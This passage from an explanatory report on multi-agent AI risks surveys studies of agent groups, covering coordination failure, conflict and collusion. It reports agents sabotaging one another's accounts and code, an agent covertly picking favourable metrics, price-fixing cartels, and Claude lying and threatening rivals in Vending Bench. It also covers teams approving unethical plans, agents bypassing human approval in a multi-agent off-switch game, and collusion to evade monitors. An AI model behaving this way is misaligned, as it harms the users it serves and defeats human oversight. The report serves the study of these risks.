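| Approving the order earns nothing. | No change | Fewer approvals | No change | No change |
| The checker believes a human wrote the order. | No change | No change | Fewer approvals | Fewer approvals |
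| The mistake wastes some paper but harms nobody. | No change | No change | No change | Fewer approvals |

Each change should be tested on new agents, because Cahyono's colluding agents kept colluding after their reward had stopped. The researchers should also use orders written by both humans and AIs, and tell the checker the truth about the author only half the time. This would distinguish a preference for a writing style, where approvals depend on who actually wrote the order, from a preference for human or AI authors, where approvals depend on who the checker believes wrote it.

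The researchers would need about 390 runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in approvals from 50 to 40 percent. The basic version and the four changes would take nearly 2,000 runs in total, not much more than the 1,325 in Cahyono's study. Several explanations could be true at once, in which case approvals would fall a little under several of the changes.

A common aim of weakening humans would be the hardest to detect, because an AI with that aim would gain nothing by harming a simulated patient. If it suspected a test, it would do better to report the mistake.

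## Do groups of AI agents behave as safely as their members?

Developers test most AI models one at a time. A bank might check that a model refuses to approve illegal loans, then put twelve copies of it to work in its loan department, each with its own job. The group may be less careful than a single copy, even though its members could catch one another's mistakes. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, hundreds of agents took part without any apparent wish to harm people.

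### Failing to coordinate, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Suppose AIs dispatch a city's ambulances. If two AIs with the same goal both send an ambulance to one accident and neither sends one to a second accident, they have failed to coordinate. If they work for rival ambulance companies and block each other's calls, they are in conflict. If the rivals agree to charge patients the same high price, they are colluding. Aligning each AI with its owner doesn't prevent conflict, because the owners' interests may clash.

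Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may hide information from one another or be unable to make believable promises, which are the two problems in the bargaining model of war. Small errors may spread through a network, and agents that keep adapting to one another may drive each other to extremes. Competition may favour badly behaved agents. A group may also acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has, and connecting many agents gives attackers more ways to break in.

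Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on all three kinds of failure. In one, up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but most were never added, often because they clashed with one another. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by not editing one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Making one agent the chief executive hardly helped. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) suggests that this was because the title gave the agent no power to cancel other agents' work.

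Groups did better at finding security flaws, where agents depend less on one another. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed four times as much text and could search more of the code. Where both searched the same code, the group and the separate agents found about the same number of flaws per amount of text processed.

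### Three copies of Claude and one program

To study conflict, Anthropic asked three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine. One copy had to use the programming language Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work and assumed it was deliberate. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept finding and stopping the others' programs, and planted harmful code that seemed to come from a rival. In the bargaining model's terms, they fought because of private information, since none of them knew the others' instructions.

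Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force.** One agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one agent gave up.
- **Truce.** All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **No settlement.** The agents were still fighting after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

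However, more capable models weren't always more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out first, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, though by then the other agents could no longer resist and depended on the winner's goodwill. It concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also be quicker to use force.

A truce could also be bad for the users. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to compare how the program performed in each language and keep the best version. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the other two gave up the work their users had asked for. In many other truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide, which all three users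 would presumably have wanted.

The experiment doesn't show how often such fights happen. The researchers created the clash themselves and gave every agent full control of the shared machine, and *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that these two conditions seldom occur together in ordinary use. Anthropic says something it saw in real use inspired the experiment, but gives no details.

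### Sellers that matched their prices

Anthropic studied collusion with a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and customers buy the cheapest. In theory, even two sellers should undercut each other until the price is barely above cost. Between three and eight agents played, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel started colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When agents could not send messages, they watched a public list of prices and matched one another to the penny.

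Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because fierce competition would also make every price the same. We would need to know how far above cost the prices settled, and Anthropic gives no figure for this.

Sellers can nevertheless collude without talking if they expect to meet again. Suppose *n* sellers share a total profit of 1 in each round, and each values the next round's profit at a fraction *γ* of the same profit now. A seller that slightly undercuts the rest takes nearly the whole profit once, but then they all cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything. Sharing is better when

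*(1/n) / (1 − γ) > 1*, that is, *γ > 1 − 1/n*

With three sellers, *γ* must be above 0.67, and with eight, above 0.875. Collusion is therefore harder with more sellers, but it is easier when sellers can change their prices quickly. If AIs change their prices every minute, a seller that undercuts the others gains for only a minute before the others respond, so *γ* is very close to 1. Prices might then stay high even if a regulator banned private messages and the sellers sent none.

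### When every agent has the same idea

Copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their part of the project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program.

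The agents could talk to one another in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Ruthenis suggested that AIs that reason alike would cooperate, because each would know that the others will choose as it does. This result is only weak evidence against his suggestion, because he had superintelligences in mind.

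Agents that behave the same way can also use up a shared resource. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number, and they had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. This could happen without any agent intending it. A request limit that the agents could not change would probably have prevented it.

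For people who hope that many AIs will check one another, the most worrying possibility is that they all miss the same danger. The benefit of having many AIs depends on their being independent, and copies are not. Suppose each checker misses a dangerous fault with probability *m*. In a share *c* of cases, the checkers are so alike that they all reach the same verdict, and in the rest they judge independently. The chance that all *k* checkers miss the fault is

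*P = c · m + (1 − c) · mᵏ*

If *m* is 10 percent and the checkers are independent, three checkers will all miss the fault 0.1 percent of the time. If *c* is 20 percent, all three will miss it about 2.1 percent of the time, and even with ten checkers, all of them will miss it 2 percent of the time. The bank would gain more from adding one checker that makes different mistakes than from adding seven more copies. Anderson similarly recommends using a different model to monitor AIs, ideally one from a different family.

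Agents can also go wrong together without communicating. Anderson points out that many agents in an AI company may work on the same code or read the same websites. If something there makes one agent misbehave, it could do the same to the others, even if none of them had a lasting aim of its own. He also mentions research by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that bad behaviour spreading from agent to agent is easy to limit at present.

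Even when agents know different things, the group may not use what they know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents should have been enough to show which option was right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right. If only one of the bank's twelve agents notices that a loan is illegal, it may similarly fail to persuade the rest.

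### Why a team may be less ethical than one agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of team by giving 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to propose a business plan, for example to increase a regional bank's profits. Each of these ten came from a case in which American regulators had accused a company of breaking the law. In the other two, the agents wrote software that recommended news articles or decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

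The sepsis task shows how ethics and business goals could conflict. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home, and a quarter of the patients had sepsis. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, if sending one home costs 1 unit, a system that treats only the 25 with sepsis spends 275 units. A system that treats only 20 of them spends 240 units but sends five people with sepsis home.

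The table shows how much an organisation's scores differed from a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | +0.55 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 |

Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often than organisations did, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. But this explained only about 22 percent of the gap in ethics scores between the two for Opus 4.1. An AI graded the consultancy plans using principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Human raters who judged 74 of the plans also found the organisations less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

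Part of the reason was the division of labour. An agent that saw the whole plan often raised ethical concerns, whereas one that only searched the web or projected profits seldom did. When agents did object, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the plan went ahead without them. Reviewers also approved work too easily. In one run, an agent wrote a strategy that recommended as much false news as possible, and a colleague that had designed a more balanced system approved it without mentioning the difference.

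The results depend heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap between organisations and single agents nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, and newer models have come out since. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organisation, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. A team can therefore be less ethical than a single agent, though it isn't always, and testing one agent won't reveal the difference. A company that compared only business results would have chosen the Opus 4.1 organisation, so competition could favour the less ethical arrangement.

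### When agents that accept correction stop waiting for it

People may still be able to correct a group of agents if every member lets them. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explained why an AI might accept correction willingly. Suppose an AI can act, switch itself off or wait for a human to decide, but isn't sure whether acting would do good or harm. If it trusts the human's judgement, it should wait, because the human will allow a good action and stop a harmful one.

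Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show mathematically that this may not hold for a group. They start with a single AI and a human who sometimes makes mistakes. The AI's estimate of how much good its action would do follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how error-prone the human is. The AI prefers to wait when

*|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)*

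so it waits if it is uncertain enough and trusts the human enough.

In their example, two AIs, A and B, each control one advertising campaign for the same firm. Each can launch its campaign without permission, ask the marketing manager or scrap it. Both want the firm to make money, but each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm spends 40 percent of the budget on A's and 60 percent on B's. The standard deviations and *β* are all 1, so the limit for waiting is 0.5, and each AI would ask the manager if the other had scrapped its campaign. The table gives the profit that each AI expects, with A's estimate first:

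| | B launches | B asks | B scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | −0.10 / 0.10 | 0.41 / 0.03 | 0.48 / −0.48 |
| **A asks** | −0.18 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.49 / 0.01 |
| **A scraps** | −0.48 / 0.48 | 0.01 / 0.49 | 0 / 0 |

Suppose both AIs plan to ask. A expects 0.39 from asking and 0.41 from launching, so it launches. A expects less from asking because the manager might run only B's campaign, which A expects to lose money. Once A launches, B expects 0.03 from asking and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too.

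The same formula explains why A stops waiting. If B launches, A's campaign changes the firm's profit by

*z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂)*

where *u₁* and *u₂* are the profits from running only A's or only B's campaign. By A's estimate, *z* has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting is now 0.32 / 2 = 0.16, which is well below 0.384. A isn't sure that its campaign will make money, but it is fairly sure that running it is better than leaving the whole budget to B.

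If the two profits added up, B's choice would not affect how much A's campaign contributed, and both AIs would still wait. Agrawal and colleagues show that even small departures from this additivity can make the result fail. But they tested no real models, and the AIs in their analysis choose at the same time, cannot communicate and never change their estimates.

An earlier draft has another example, in which two countries' AIs respond to a cyberattack. Each AI expects a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it expects 4 and the other expects 2. Agrawal and colleagues show that both waiting and both acting are stable, so the outcome depends on what each AI expects the other to do. If an AI believes the other will act with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4 − *p* from acting and 6 − 4*p* from waiting, so it acts when *p* is above two-thirds.

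In the cyberattack example, the countries could keep both AIs waiting by convincing each that the other would wait. That wouldn't work for the two campaigns, because A does better by launching even when B asks the manager for approval. The firm would have to make it impossible to launch a campaign without that approval.

### The trade-off in training

Developers could try to train agents not to fail in these ways, but training them to cooperate more makes collusion more likely, while training them to compete more makes conflict more likely. For example, people want two companies' delivery robots to agree on which goes first through a narrow street, but not on a minimum delivery fee. Robots that have simply learnt to cooperate may also agree on the fee, and robots that have simply learnt to compete may fail to agree even on who goes first.

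Anderson expects different kinds of training to create different dangers. Agents that learn to work in teams may drop their own task too readily when a group gives them another. If the training also limits how much they can write, they may develop a shorthand that people can't follow. Agents rewarded for their individual contributions to a team's work may claim credit for what others did or hide their methods so that nobody can copy them. Agents that learn by competing for money may become exploitative.

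In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AIs run rival vending machine businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. The cartels show that competitive training can lead to collusion as well as conflict, since a seller that cares only about profit will join a cartel if that increases its profit.

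An agent that is too keen to agree can also let down the people it works for. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) imagine AIs working for a charity, two governments and a transport company to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All four organisations want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. If the charity's AI has learnt mainly to reach agreements, it may accept a plan that suits whoever bargains hardest.

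Developers therefore need to teach agents to tell when cooperation serves the people affected. They could train agents on pairs of similar cases, such as the robots' agreements about the street and the fee, and reward them for treating the two differently. Using another AI to catch bad behaviour may not be enough. Anderson warns that as long as the behaviour earns a high reward, agents will have reason to do it more subtly, or to collude to hide it from the monitor.

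### What copies of one model cannot show

Anthropic tested only Claude models, and in the turf war all three agents ran on the same one. Agents in real use will often come from different companies and have different instructions and experience. Anthropic expects them to vary more than its agents did, which could make correlated failures rarer. But different models might have more trouble ending a conflict. A copy of Mythos 5 may accept another copy's apology because it would have written a similar one, while another company's model might treat it as a trick.

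A few aggressive agents could also do a lot of damage in a mixed population. Anthropic counts a truce only if all three agents agree to it. If a fifth of agents never agreed to one, and each conflict involved three agents chosen at random, at most 0.8³, or 51 percent, of conflicts could end in a truce, however peaceful the other agents were. Mythos 5's 98 percent comes from conflicts with its own copies, so it is little evidence of how the model would treat such an agent.

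Researchers could repeat the experiment with mixed groups. Five models can form 35 different groups of three: five with a single model, 20 with two different models and ten with three. At 120 runs per group, that makes 4,200 runs. The researchers should rotate which model gets which programming language and repeat some runs without giving the agents full control of the machine. They should also record whether each user got what they asked for or had a say in the settlement.

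Simulations such as Emergence World 2, which a start-up made, can follow more agents for longer. But their results depend on the rules their makers choose, and agents may behave differently when real money or computers are at stake.

Only records from real use can show how often groups of agents fail. Companies would have to report both what went wrong and how long their agents spent sharing systems, because ten conflicts would be alarming in a thousand hours but not in a billion. They would also have to report which models were involved, so that researchers could compare mixed groups with groups of copies of one model.
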